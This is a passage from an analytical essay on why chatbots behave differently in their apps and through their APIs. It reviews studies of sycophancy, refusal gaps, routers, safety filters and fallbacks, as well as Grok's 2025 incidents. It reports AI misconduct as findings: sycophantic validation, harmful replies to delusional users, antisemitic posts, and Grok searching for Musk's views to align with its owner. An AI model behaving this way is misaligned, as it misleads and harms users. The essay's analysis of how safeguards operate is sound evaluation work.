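| Control | What it removes | What stays unknown |
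|---|---|---|
| New browser profile for each run | Cookies and stored data from earlier runs | Other signals the service may collect, such as the browser's technical fingerprint |
| Memory, chat history and tools off; for Gemini, a request not to search, on both routes | Saved facts about the user and most search results | Whether Gemini always obeyed the request |
| Same network and, within each company, same subscription | Visible differences between accounts | Hidden routing, and trials that give some users a different version |
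| Both routes receive a question within seconds | Updates between one test and the other | Whether the company updates both routes together |
| Same conversion to plain text and same grading | Effects of formatting on the score | Filtering before the text reached the page |

Wang and colleagues checked some of these controls on BBQ, the social bias benchmark. Three accounts from each company gave similar scores, although ChatGPT's ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%. They write in the main text that each question got a new chat, but in an appendix that all 200 questions were asked in sequence in a single session. The difference probably matters little, because extra runs with a new chat for each question gave almost the same scores (83.1% compared with 84.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 93.7% compared with 93.9% for GPT-5.3 Instant).

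None of the controls can establish that the app and the API use the same checkpoint. When both were tested through the API, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, regardless of which scored higher. A company that ran a slightly newer or older version in its app without announcing it could therefore produce gaps as large as most of those Wang and colleagues found.

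### A small average gap with a wide spread

On average, systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat product (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven scored lower in the chat product, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking).

The gaps vary widely around the average. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 had a statistically significant gap, and two of those favored the app. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.5 points higher in ChatGPT than through the API on BBQ and 3.1 points higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On ARC, a set of science questions, the average gap was only 0.3 points. The largest gap was on AITA, where Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both parties in 27.4% of the conflicts through the API and 55.8% in the app.

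AITA accounts for much of the overall difference. The simple average of the nine benchmark gaps is about 3.5 points, or about 2.4 without AITA. Someone who wants to know how a product treats its users can't rely on comparing exam scores, and has to test the behavior in question in both the chat product and the API.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the apps' behavior through the API by adding publicly circulated system prompts for five of the systems. The prompts lowered the agreement between two API runs on the same question from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the 94.8% in the apps.

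The scores didn't move closer overall. Wang and colleagues report that the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The individual results in their appendix average out lower, at about 3.8 points without the prompt and 4.2 with it. The two sets of figures don't match, but on either one the prompt failed to close the gap. A few of the individual results explain why:

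| System and benchmark | API alone | API with circulated prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, AITA | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

A higher AITA score means less sycophancy. Adding the circulated system prompt brought GPT-5.4's API score on that test close to ChatGPT's. For Gemini, the prompt moved the API score past the chat product's, and for Opus 4.6 it moved the score further away. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word in a sentence refers to, the prompt had little effect on a 19-point gap between the API and the chat product. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so these results don't rule out the real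 system prompts as the cause of the differences.

Changing the amount of randomness had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight. These tests covered only two benchmarks and did not include AITA or WinoGrande, which had the largest gaps.

The study also provides little evidence about filters. Wang and colleagues did not score refusals or other unusable answers, and only 71 of 102,048 responses went unscored. To find out whether products refuse more than APIs, researchers need prompts that are likely to cause refusals.

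### Refusals, warnings and the choice of judge

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through the companies' websites and APIs. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other subjects such as violence and drugs. Some were requests for help with a crime, and others were ordinary questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square. The researchers then compared each pair of responses and recorded which one was more *moderated*, counting warnings and evasions as well as refusals.

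They conclude that the websites are consistently stricter than the APIs. The size of the difference depends heavily on who made the comparison:

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter / API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter / API stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators, working together | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

For ChatGPT, the ratio is 1.4 to 1 based on GPT-4o's judgments and 15.6 to 1 based on Claude Haiku's. The human annotators saw a difference between the chat product and the API in only four of the 100 ChatGPT pairs, and their judgments matched Claude Haiku's on 14% of all 100.

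A sign test on these counts ignores the ties and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each route were equally likely to be the stricter one. For GPT-4o's judgments, that probability is about 12% for Gemini (18 against 9) and 47% for ChatGPT (18 against 13). The human counts are even less conclusive. Only Claude Haiku's judgments show a split clearly beyond chance, and they also differ most from the human judgments.

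Lipphardt and colleagues also used a fourth method, a small classifier that labeled each response separately as moderated or not, and its results partly contradict the conclusion. For ChatGPT, it marked 86% of the website's responses and 26% of the API's as moderated. For Gemini, it marked 78% on the website and 89% through the API, so the API was stricter by this measure.

The design has other weaknesses. Each statement went through each route only once, so some differences may be random. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no harmless statements for comparison. The two routes also received slightly different input. Every statement followed an instruction to respond as an expert, which the researchers sent as a system prompt through the API but had to type into the user's message on the website. Models can respond differently to the same words in those two positions, so this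 difference alone might have produced a gap.

Response length is more informative. Gemini's responses were 34% longer through the API than on its website, while ChatGPT's were about twice as long on its website as through the API. A filter that blocks or cuts off answers would make them shorter, so it can't explain why ChatGPT's website responses were longer and, according to most of the judges, more cautious. A system prompt, different settings or different weights could explain both differences.

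*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, a study of how chatbots rate a pseudo-scientific claim, found a clearer gap in refusals. The researchers asked each model to score a statement about migration and the "integrity" of populations from 0 to 100 for scientific reliability. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 web runs but gave a score of 25 in all 20 API runs. The refusals explained that a score would lend scientific credibility to loaded claims about human populations. A model probably wrote something that specific, so the likely causes of the gap are a hidden prompt, different settings or different weights, rather than a filter that simply blocked the prompt.

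OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs but gave scores in ChatGPT, so one can't assume that the chat product is always stricter.

### Sycophancy and harmful conversations

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) avoided some of these problems with a much larger sample of 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Klem and Peters sent each prompt three times to each chat product and once to each API with default settings. Where the API allowed it, they sent the prompt again with the randomness setting at zero.

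They measured four kinds of sycophancy with material from the AITA forum. One of them, *moral sycophancy*, is telling both sides of a conflict that they are in the right, which Wang and colleagues also tested. The models had to reply with only a verdict, so this part didn't need a judge model. GPT-4o judged the other three, which were validating the user, softening criticism, and accepting the user's description of the situation.

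Where results differed, the chat product was usually more sycophantic than the API. Claude softened criticism 31.2 percentage points more often in the chat product. ChatGPT accepted the user's description 29.9 points more often there, and its moral sycophancy was 24.2 points higher.

The largest difference was in the other direction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash told both sides they were in the right in 82.3% of the conflicts through the API, compared with 43.0% in the app. A researcher who used only the API might conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model to agree with almost anyone, while one who used only the app would describe a much more even-handed model.

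Randomness is unlikely to explain the differences between the app and the API. Klem and Peters analyzed the three app runs separately and reached the same conclusion each time for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and behavior. Setting the API's randomness to zero changed none of the 12 conclusions they could check.

Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may partly reflect its development in China, where norms of social harmony might favor consistent moral judgments. Culture might help explain a difference between DeepSeek and an American company, but the same company built both DeepSeek's chat product and its API. Culture could explain the gap between them only if DeepSeek added something to one and not the other, or used different weights, and the explanation doesn't identify any such difference.

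The results for ChatGPT also don't match those of Wang and colleagues, who found no significant difference in moral sycophancy between the API and ChatGPT for GPT-5.3 Instant. The model sided with both parties in 32.4% of conflicts through the API and 29.4% in ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues used business accounts and 100 conflicts. Klem and Peters used 1,000 conflicts and, unlike Wang and colleagues, told the model to give only a verdict. Any of these differences could matter, so a gap that one study finds in ChatGPT may not appear with another type of account or another way of asking.

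Long conversations are harder to compare. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to people with signs of mania or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, starting with one of 14 opening messages and continuing for 20 turns. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful conduct, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and helpful conduct, such as disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

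The average scores per turn were:

| Model | Harmful: API | Harmful: ChatGPT | Helpful: API | Helpful: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in ChatGPT than through the API, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse, but the evidence for the GPT-5 result is much weaker. Each condition had only 14 conversations, and their scores varied widely. Assuming the conversations are independent, the difference in harmful conduct is about 2.7 times its standard error (a measure of how far chance might move the result) for GPT-4o, but only 0.4 times for GPT-5. The evidence that GPT-5 did worse comes mainly from a drop in helpful conduct, which is about 1.8 times its standard error.

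The prompts were identical only at the start, because Kimi K2 responded to what the chatbot wrote. A small early difference could have grown over the conversation. But with GPT-4o, the API version was already more prone to escalation and delusion in the first turns, and the gap narrowed until the two routes were about the same after turn 15.

Kirgis and colleagues point to ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations as one possible cause, since there was no sign that the API used one. If the router switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model during the tests, some replies under GPT-4o's name came from a better-behaved model. This would fit the largest difference, which was that GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API.

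A paired test should use the developer's API directly, because an intermediary is another possible cause of any gap between the chat product and the API. Kirgis and colleagues reached OpenAI's models through the intermediary OpenRouter. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* tried OpenRouter too but abandoned it, because its results differed from those of the developers' own APIs by up to 10 points on the paper's 100-point scale.

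### The same name a few months later

A gap between the chat product and the API holds only for the time of the test, because either service can change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with an earlier benchmark project's August results for the same 14 opening messages. GPT-4o had changed little, but GPT-5 had gone from about ten times as much harmful conduct as helpful conduct to roughly the reverse. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations.

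According to OpenAI's documentation, the API model name *gpt-5-chat-latest* "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT." A name like this is useful for a paired test because it is supposed to follow the app. But the name can stay the same while the weights change, so a researcher who tests the app in August and the API in October may be comparing two versions.

The product can also change while the API stays the same. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the web scored the pseudo-scientific statement anywhere from 10 to 92, averaging 33.2. Two weeks later, the average was 71.0 and the scores hardly varied. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* calls this a silent patch, and notes that on November 7 Elon Musk shared a post citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts.

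The web service may instead have started sending requests to a different model, Grok 4 Fast, while still displaying the name Grok 4. This explanation fits the numbers just as well, since Grok 4 Fast scored 70.0 through the API later that month. The API scores didn't move, so the change happened on the web side, but it could have come from a prompt or from different weights.

Grok 4.1 Fast showed the sharpest contrast in the study. In November 2025, its average scores were close, at 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In February 2026, the API average was 75.0 and the web average was 5.5. The web version gave a score of 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. In one run it answered 40 and then added a 0. Grok's reasoning modes on the web explained their scores, which averaged 19.0 and 33.7. The researchers therefore interpret the zeros as a malfunction rather than careful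 criticism of pseudo-science, which seems right. Someone running a paired test and recording only the averages would have missed the malfunction.

### The place a request comes from

Researchers can also send the same prompt by the same route from different locations. A model receives text, and that text doesn't include the user's network address unless another part of the service adds it. If the same English question repeatedly gets an answer in one country and a refusal in another, the difference can't come from the weights alone. A filter might apply regional rules, a router might choose a different model, a search might return local results, or a hidden prompt might mention the user's country. To test for a hidden prompt, a researcher can name each country in the system prompt through the API and check whether the responses differ in the same way.

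Language is different because it is part of the model's input. Training can make a model more likely to discuss a subject in one language than in another, even if the developer didn't intend this. A filter can also respond to language, as DeepSeek's error codes for Chinese prompts suggest. A difference in responses between languages could therefore come from the weights or from a product layer.

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), an earlier study of content moderation by Lipphardt and colleagues, examined both language and location, covering 12 locations. To separate their effects, a researcher has to change one at a time, for example by asking the same question in German and in English from both Berlin and Chicago. If refusals depend on the network address in both languages, a product layer is using the location. If they depend on the language in both cities, the cause could be training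 or a filter that reads the text.

A service may also determine a user's country from the billing address, phone number or browser's language settings, so a remote server in Berlin may not make an American account look German. A comparison of the app with the API should keep location fixed. All the requests in *Dual Standards* came from California, so location can't explain the gaps it found.

### What follows from a gap, or from none

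If the app and the API use the same weights and settings, give the model the same complete input and apply no filters, any given behavior is equally likely on both, and results will differ only by chance. If repeated tests show a gap too large to be chance, at least one of those conditions is false, and it may be the one about the weights.

A gap between the chat product and the API can't by itself identify the cause, but changing the prompt, search and routing one at a time can narrow it down. The gap also doesn't make the API result the model's "real" behavior. DeepSeek's 82.3% is the rate for one kind of prompt without a product's system prompt, and it could change with different wording or a short instruction.

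If the app and the API show no gap, the API is a reasonable substitute for the app on the prompts and date of the test, provided the test used enough prompts. If 100 different prompts produce no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement on prompts of that kind could still be about 3%. The test also needs questions on which the two could plausibly differ. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.6% of the ARC questions correctly on both routes, but its AITA results differed by 11 points, so a test using only the easy science questions would have missed the gap in conduct.

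Equal refusal rates in the app and the API are especially easy to misread as a result of training. The rates can match even if a filter blocks some requests in the app and the model refuses different ones through the API. Comparing individual prompts as well as totals can reveal this. The same filter can also operate on both routes, so when the app and the API both refuse a prompt, the researcher should check the status fields in the API response before attributing the refusal to training.

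## Changing one product layer at a time: prompts, search, routing and safeguards

To find out which layer makes an app behave differently from an API, a researcher can change one layer and keep the others fixed. If the frequency of a behavior then changes by more than chance would explain, that layer affects the behavior, at least for that model and with the other layers as they were.

Outsiders can switch only some of the layers themselves. For the rest, they depend on what the developer publishes.

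### Adding and removing a published prompt

Few developers publish the system prompts of their chat products. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025. Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading models.

A researcher can test a published system prompt by using the API to send the app's model each question several times with the prompt and several times without it. The prompt has to go in the system position with its blanks filled in, such as the one for the current date and time in Claude's prompt. If the behavior appears only with the prompt, the researcher can delete one passage at a time to find the one responsible.

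Anthropic made a similar comparison before it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives results for the API without a system prompt and for the Claude.ai app with a nearly final version of its prompt. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it uses in production, so the prompt is the main known difference between the two sets of results.

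| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: harmless replies | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single harmless requests on sensitive subjects: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm: appropriate conduct | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Long conversations about child safety: appropriate conduct | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

On single harmful requests, the share of replies that gave harmful help fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. The prompt also changed how Fable 5.1 ranked against other Claude models. Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless rate of the five models Anthropic tested through the API, but the second highest of four in the app, 0.01 points behind Fable 5. Someone who used the app to judge which model Anthropic had trained most cautiously would have ranked Fable 5.1 near the top.

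Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 through the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then went into detail about how to inject more safely. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison compared the app's published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* and found a new paragraph that tells Claude not to give dosing instructions and to point users to harm-reduction websites instead. An outsider could delete that paragraph and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

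The new prompt also has a long section that forbids Claude from reproducing song lyrics. Users who met more refusals after the update might have thought that Anthropic had retrained the model. A researcher can test this by running the old and new models with each prompt. If refusals increase with the new prompt on either model, the prompt is the cause. If they increase with the new model under either prompt, the cause is in the weights.

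### Gaps in the published text

A published prompt may be only part of what the model receives. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending abusive conversations, and the answer included detailed rules that aren't in the published prompt. According to the answer, the app adds separate blocks of text for this tool, memory, past chats, web search and file creation. A model's description of its own input can be wrong, and the model might have learned such rules in training. But the Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic's published text has left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

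Published prompts can also be out of date. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated its collection of Grok prompts on November 18, 2025. A researcher who tested a current Grok model with those prompts would be using text about ten months old.

Even a recently updated collection of published prompts can lack a relevant instruction. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts partly on one line in Grok's instructions. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically.

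xAI's collection also includes prefix prompts that the company adds to API requests for Grok models. A researcher who sends no system prompt may therefore still be testing the model with xAI's text in front of the question.

These gaps affect a negative result more than a positive one. If adding the published text produces the behavior, that text is enough to cause it in that model, whatever else the app contains. If adding the text has no effect, the cause could be the weights, a missing passage, an old version or another layer. Wang and colleagues' test of circulated prompts had this weakness.

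Some researchers instead ask a chatbot to recite its system prompt. This works best with search turned off. In July 2025, a screenshot seemed to show the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, but Willison noted that Heavy might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

### Turning search off, or supplying the documents

Turning off search in an app can also change the hidden prompt. In May 2025, the Chinese developer site Volcengine reposted xAI's prompt template for Grok 3 (*Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, 2025). The template is a small program that assembles the prompt. Unless a setting named *disable_search* is on, it includes a sentence about Grok's ability to search the web and the social network X. If the app's search switch controls that setting, turning search off removes both the retrieved documents and that sentence, and either removal could cause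 a change in behavior.

Through the API, a researcher can keep the prompt the same and supply the documents by hand:

1. Ask the question with search on, and save the search terms and every document that comes back.
2. Turn search off and ask again, with the same documents in the input.
3. Ask again with no documents.
4. Ask again with documents of similar length from other sources.

If the behavior appears in steps 1 and 2 but not in steps 3 and 4, the particular documents cause it. If it appears in all four, search isn't needed to produce it. If it appears only in step 1, the model may treat text in search results differently from text in the user's message, or the saved documents may be incomplete.

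In many products the model writes its own search terms, so what it searches for is part of its behavior. Supplying documents by hand removes this behavior from the test, though it may be worth studying, since a model might read sources fairly but search for them in a biased way. The researcher therefore needs to record the search terms as well as the final answers over many runs.

### Detecting a change of model

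In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT router for sensitive conversations. It is hard to isolate because users can't simply turn it off. It can also switch models between messages, so a researcher has to ask ChatGPT which model is active after every reply and record the answer.

A simple test would be to start one chat with a message that expresses acute distress and another with a neutral message of the same length, then ask the same question in both. If the answers differ, the router may have switched models, or the first message could have changed the answer without a switch, because it is also part of the model's input. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher can send the same two conversations through the API, where the model name stays fixed. A much larger difference in ChatGPT than in the API would suggest that the app is adding something, and the model names can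 show whether it is routing.

On most interfaces, when a classifier flags a cyber request to Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that the classifiers consistently fired in all its tests of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1's performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1. An outsider who ran a cyber test on Fable 5.1 without checking for fallbacks would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

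A fallback, which hands blocked requests to another model, can change how a system behaves as well as what it can do. Anthropic ran an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios, plays the user and tries to draw bad behavior out of another. The system being tested sent requests blocked for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those blocked for biology or AI research to Opus 5. These fallbacks reduced access to dangerous skills, but they made the system's scores for conduct slightly worse on several measures because the conversation continued with a model that behaved less well.

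### One model with different safeguards

Outsiders usually can't remove a developer's filters, but a developer may release the same model with and without some of them. For example, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is limited to people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

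Fable 5.1's cyber filter has two stages. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the two releases receive the same input and only Fable 5.1 stops, the cause is the difference in safeguards, not the training.

Removing safeguards can have a very large effect. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser. The model in Fable 5.1 has the same ability and was equally willing to use it in that test. These results suggest that Fable 5.1 blocks such requests mainly because of its filter, though someone who saw only the block might conclude that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse.

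"Mythos 5.1" doesn't always mean a model without filters, which complicates comparing it with Fable 5.1. Anthropic turned safeguards off for the cyber tests, but in its audit of the full system, it ran Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except the cyber ones. In that audit, Fable 5.1 also had a fallback and Mythos 5.1 didn't, so the comparison changed both the cyber classifiers and the fallback. Running Fable 5.1 without a fallback would come closer to isolating the effect of the cyber classifiers.

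The names also have a different meaning in Anthropic's tests of harmful requests. Where that chapter distinguishes them, Mythos 5.1 is the model on the API with no system prompt, and Fable 5.1 is the model in Claude.ai with a system prompt. Neither has the additional production safeguards, so the gap between 94.67% and 99.53% is the effect of the system prompt rather than Fable's filters.

The remaining difficulty is that most outsiders can't use Mythos 5.1, so they have to rely on Anthropic for its results and for the claim that it has the same weights as Fable 5.1. Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, but these come from a different stage or kind of training, so they would differ from Fable 5.1 in their weights as well as their safeguards.

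### Four Grok incidents

Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available in its own app and as an account on X that replies to users' posts. In 2025, it attracted attention for four episodes of political or offensive behavior, and xAI publicly explained all of them. The episodes show how much an outsider can conclude from a developer's account of which layer went wrong.

In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help, and that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to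 do.

The prompt is a plausible cause, because the problem appeared and disappeared quickly and a company can add or remove an instruction within minutes. But Grok's readiness to follow an instruction that kept relevant information from users came from its training, as with the shop assistant that refused to discuss refunds.

In May 2025, Grok's account on X repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, including in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on.

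The behavior supports this explanation. A sentence added to every request can bring the same subject into unrelated conversations, and the problem started suddenly. The timing isn't conclusive, because new weights could also have caused a sudden change. xAI described the instruction without quoting it, so outsiders couldn't send the exact text through the API and check whether it had the same effect.

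The explanation is weaker for another reply from the same period. Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed about six million Jews, saying that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives." When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI hadn't said whether it was connected to the prompt change. xAI later blamed the same change, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. An instruction about South Africa doesn't obviously lead to doubts about the Holocaust. It might have made Grok suspicious of official accounts generally, but in that case the model's training determined how far the suspicion spread. To test this, xAI could have asked Grok about the Holocaust many times with and without the instruction, and published how often it expressed doubt in each case.

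On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X made antisemitic posts in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update to code "upstream" of the account had added outdated instructions the night before and was active for 16 hours. It said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments", removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and it identified three lines as the cause. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human in an engaging way. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the most detail.

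xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. This is true of the update, which by xAI's account didn't alter the weights. It isn't true of the posts, because the model wrote them. The code put the instructions into the prompt, the thread on X supplied the extremist posts, and the model turned both into new text.

Removing one line at a time is the right way to test the prompt's contribution, but xAI published no rates, so outsiders can't tell how often each line produced the behavior. The test also provides little evidence about training, because the same model was present every time. xAI wrote that the instructions had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances. If so, a few lines about tone were enough to override those values. On July 9, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user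 prompts", which also describes the model's tendencies.

Outside experts also pointed to training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that he wasn't surprised, because developers first train language models on unfiltered text from the internet. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role. These are informed but untested judgments. To test them, researchers could give several models the same three lines and the same thread, and count how many produce similar posts.

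Early reports also focused on a different line, in which xAI told Grok not to avoid well-supported claims that were "politically incorrect". xAI had added it to the published prompt over the July 4 weekend and removed it on July 8. Outsiders who tested only the published prompt would have examined that line and missed the three that xAI later blamed. Grok 4's prompt still contained a similar line a few days later. This is only weak evidence that the line wasn't enough to cause the behavior on its own, because Grok 4 was a different model in a different product.

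**July 2025: searches for Musk's opinions.** In the same week, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". Another user reported a run in which Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

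Willison found no sign of an instruction to follow Musk, although that would have been the simplest explanation. He asked Grok for its system prompt and for the instructions to its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt instructed Grok to look for sources that represented all sides. It also identified the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI", and Willison suggested that Grok had connected this to Musk's ownership of xAI and treated his opinions as relevant.

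Rewording the question also changed Grok's response. When Willison replaced "Who do you support" with "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. This fits his suggestion that asking for Grok's own opinion triggered the search for Musk's. Willison tried each wording only a few times, and his copy of the prompt came from the model, but others also saw Grok search for Musk's views. The data scientist Jeremy Howard counted 54 references to Musk's views among 64 citations in one answer, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 truth seeking AI consults Musk's stance on sensitive topics*.

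xAI largely confirmed Willison's explanation. It said that Grok reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. But it also wrote in the prompt file that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. This is the clearest admission in any of the four cases that training contributed.

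A new instruction in the prompt can suppress a behavior that came from the weights, so a successful fix doesn't show where the behavior came from. xAI also used a prompt instruction to fix a problem with search. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme about the July 8 posts and answered "MechaHitler". Willison, in *xAI*, quotes the new instruction, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. The same offensive name had reached users in two ways within about a week, first through a faulty prompt on X and then through search results.

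A researcher could test why Grok 4 searches for Musk's views by running it with and without the sentence that names xAI and counting how often it searches for him. The researcher could then turn search off and supply Musk's posts by hand to see whether they change the answer. This second test matters because a model might look up Musk's opinion without adopting it, and we can't tell from Willison's single answer whether Grok did.

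### When layers act together

In *Caught in the Cascade* (2025), Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh argue that audits examine either the model or the finished application and miss the "middle layers" between them, such as memory, system prompts and safety filters. They also object that studies of these layers usually test one at a time, and so miss how one layer changes the input to the next.

In their hypothetical example, a user tells a mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The memory layer adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights at work, which trigger a workplace counseling protocol in the chatbot's therapeutic guidelines. A safety filter then combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. Together, the layers turned a passing remark into a high-priority case, even though each may have worked as its designers intended.

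Neumann and Singh (2026) go further in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, arguing that layers can amplify, weaken or cancel one another's effects. Different companies often control the layers, so no one may see the whole system. They borrow a comparison with a blended soup, where a cook may not be able to tell which ingredient tastes wrong, and the fault may be in the combination. They say evaluators should consider these interactions in addition to testing models, not instead of testing them. Neither paper measures how often such interactions occur in real products.

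The objection is correct about tests that change only one layer from a single starting point. A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a system prompt tells a chatbot to match the tone of the sources it reads, and web search returns hostile posts. A researcher measures how often the chatbot insults someone:

| Invented rates of insulting replies | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
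| Prompt off | 1% | 1% |
| Prompt on | 1% | 41% |

The model produces insults only when the prompt and search are both on. With search off, the instruction to imitate sources has no effect because there are no sources. The model still reads the hostile posts when only the prompt is off, but it summarizes them politely. A researcher who added each layer separately to a bare API would therefore find both harmless.

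Starting from the full product gives the opposite impression. Removing the prompt lowers the rate by 40 points, and so does removing search. These drops can't be added to attribute 80 points to the two layers, because the full product's rate is only 41%. The 40-point increase requires both layers.

Measuring all four combinations solves the problem. Statisticians call this a *factorial design*, and they call the effect that appears only in combination an *interaction*. If the subscripts show whether the prompt and search are on (1) or off (0), in that order, the interaction is

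P₁₁ − P₁₀ − P₀₁ + P₀₀

The interaction here is 41 − 1 − 1 + 1, or 40 percentage points. If the effects of the two layers simply added up, it would be zero. With 200 independent replies in each cell, the standard error would be a little under four points, so chance could hardly explain an interaction this large.

The July 8 posts may have been a real case of this kind. xAI's account suggests that the damage came from combining an instruction to reflect the tone of a post with hateful threads. The instruction is harmless in a friendly thread, and without it the model might have handled a hateful thread harmlessly too. Only a test of all four combinations of instruction and thread could confirm this. The weights also matter. If another model gave 1% in every cell of the table, the 40 points would depend on the first model's training as well as on the prompt and the search results.

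The number of combinations doubles with each new layer, so four layers that can each be on or off give 16. A smaller plan tests ten of them: all layers off, all on, each one on alone, and each one off with the rest on. This would catch the interaction in the example. It could still miss an effect that two layers produce together if either of the other two can cancel it alone, because the first two are never on without at least one of the others.

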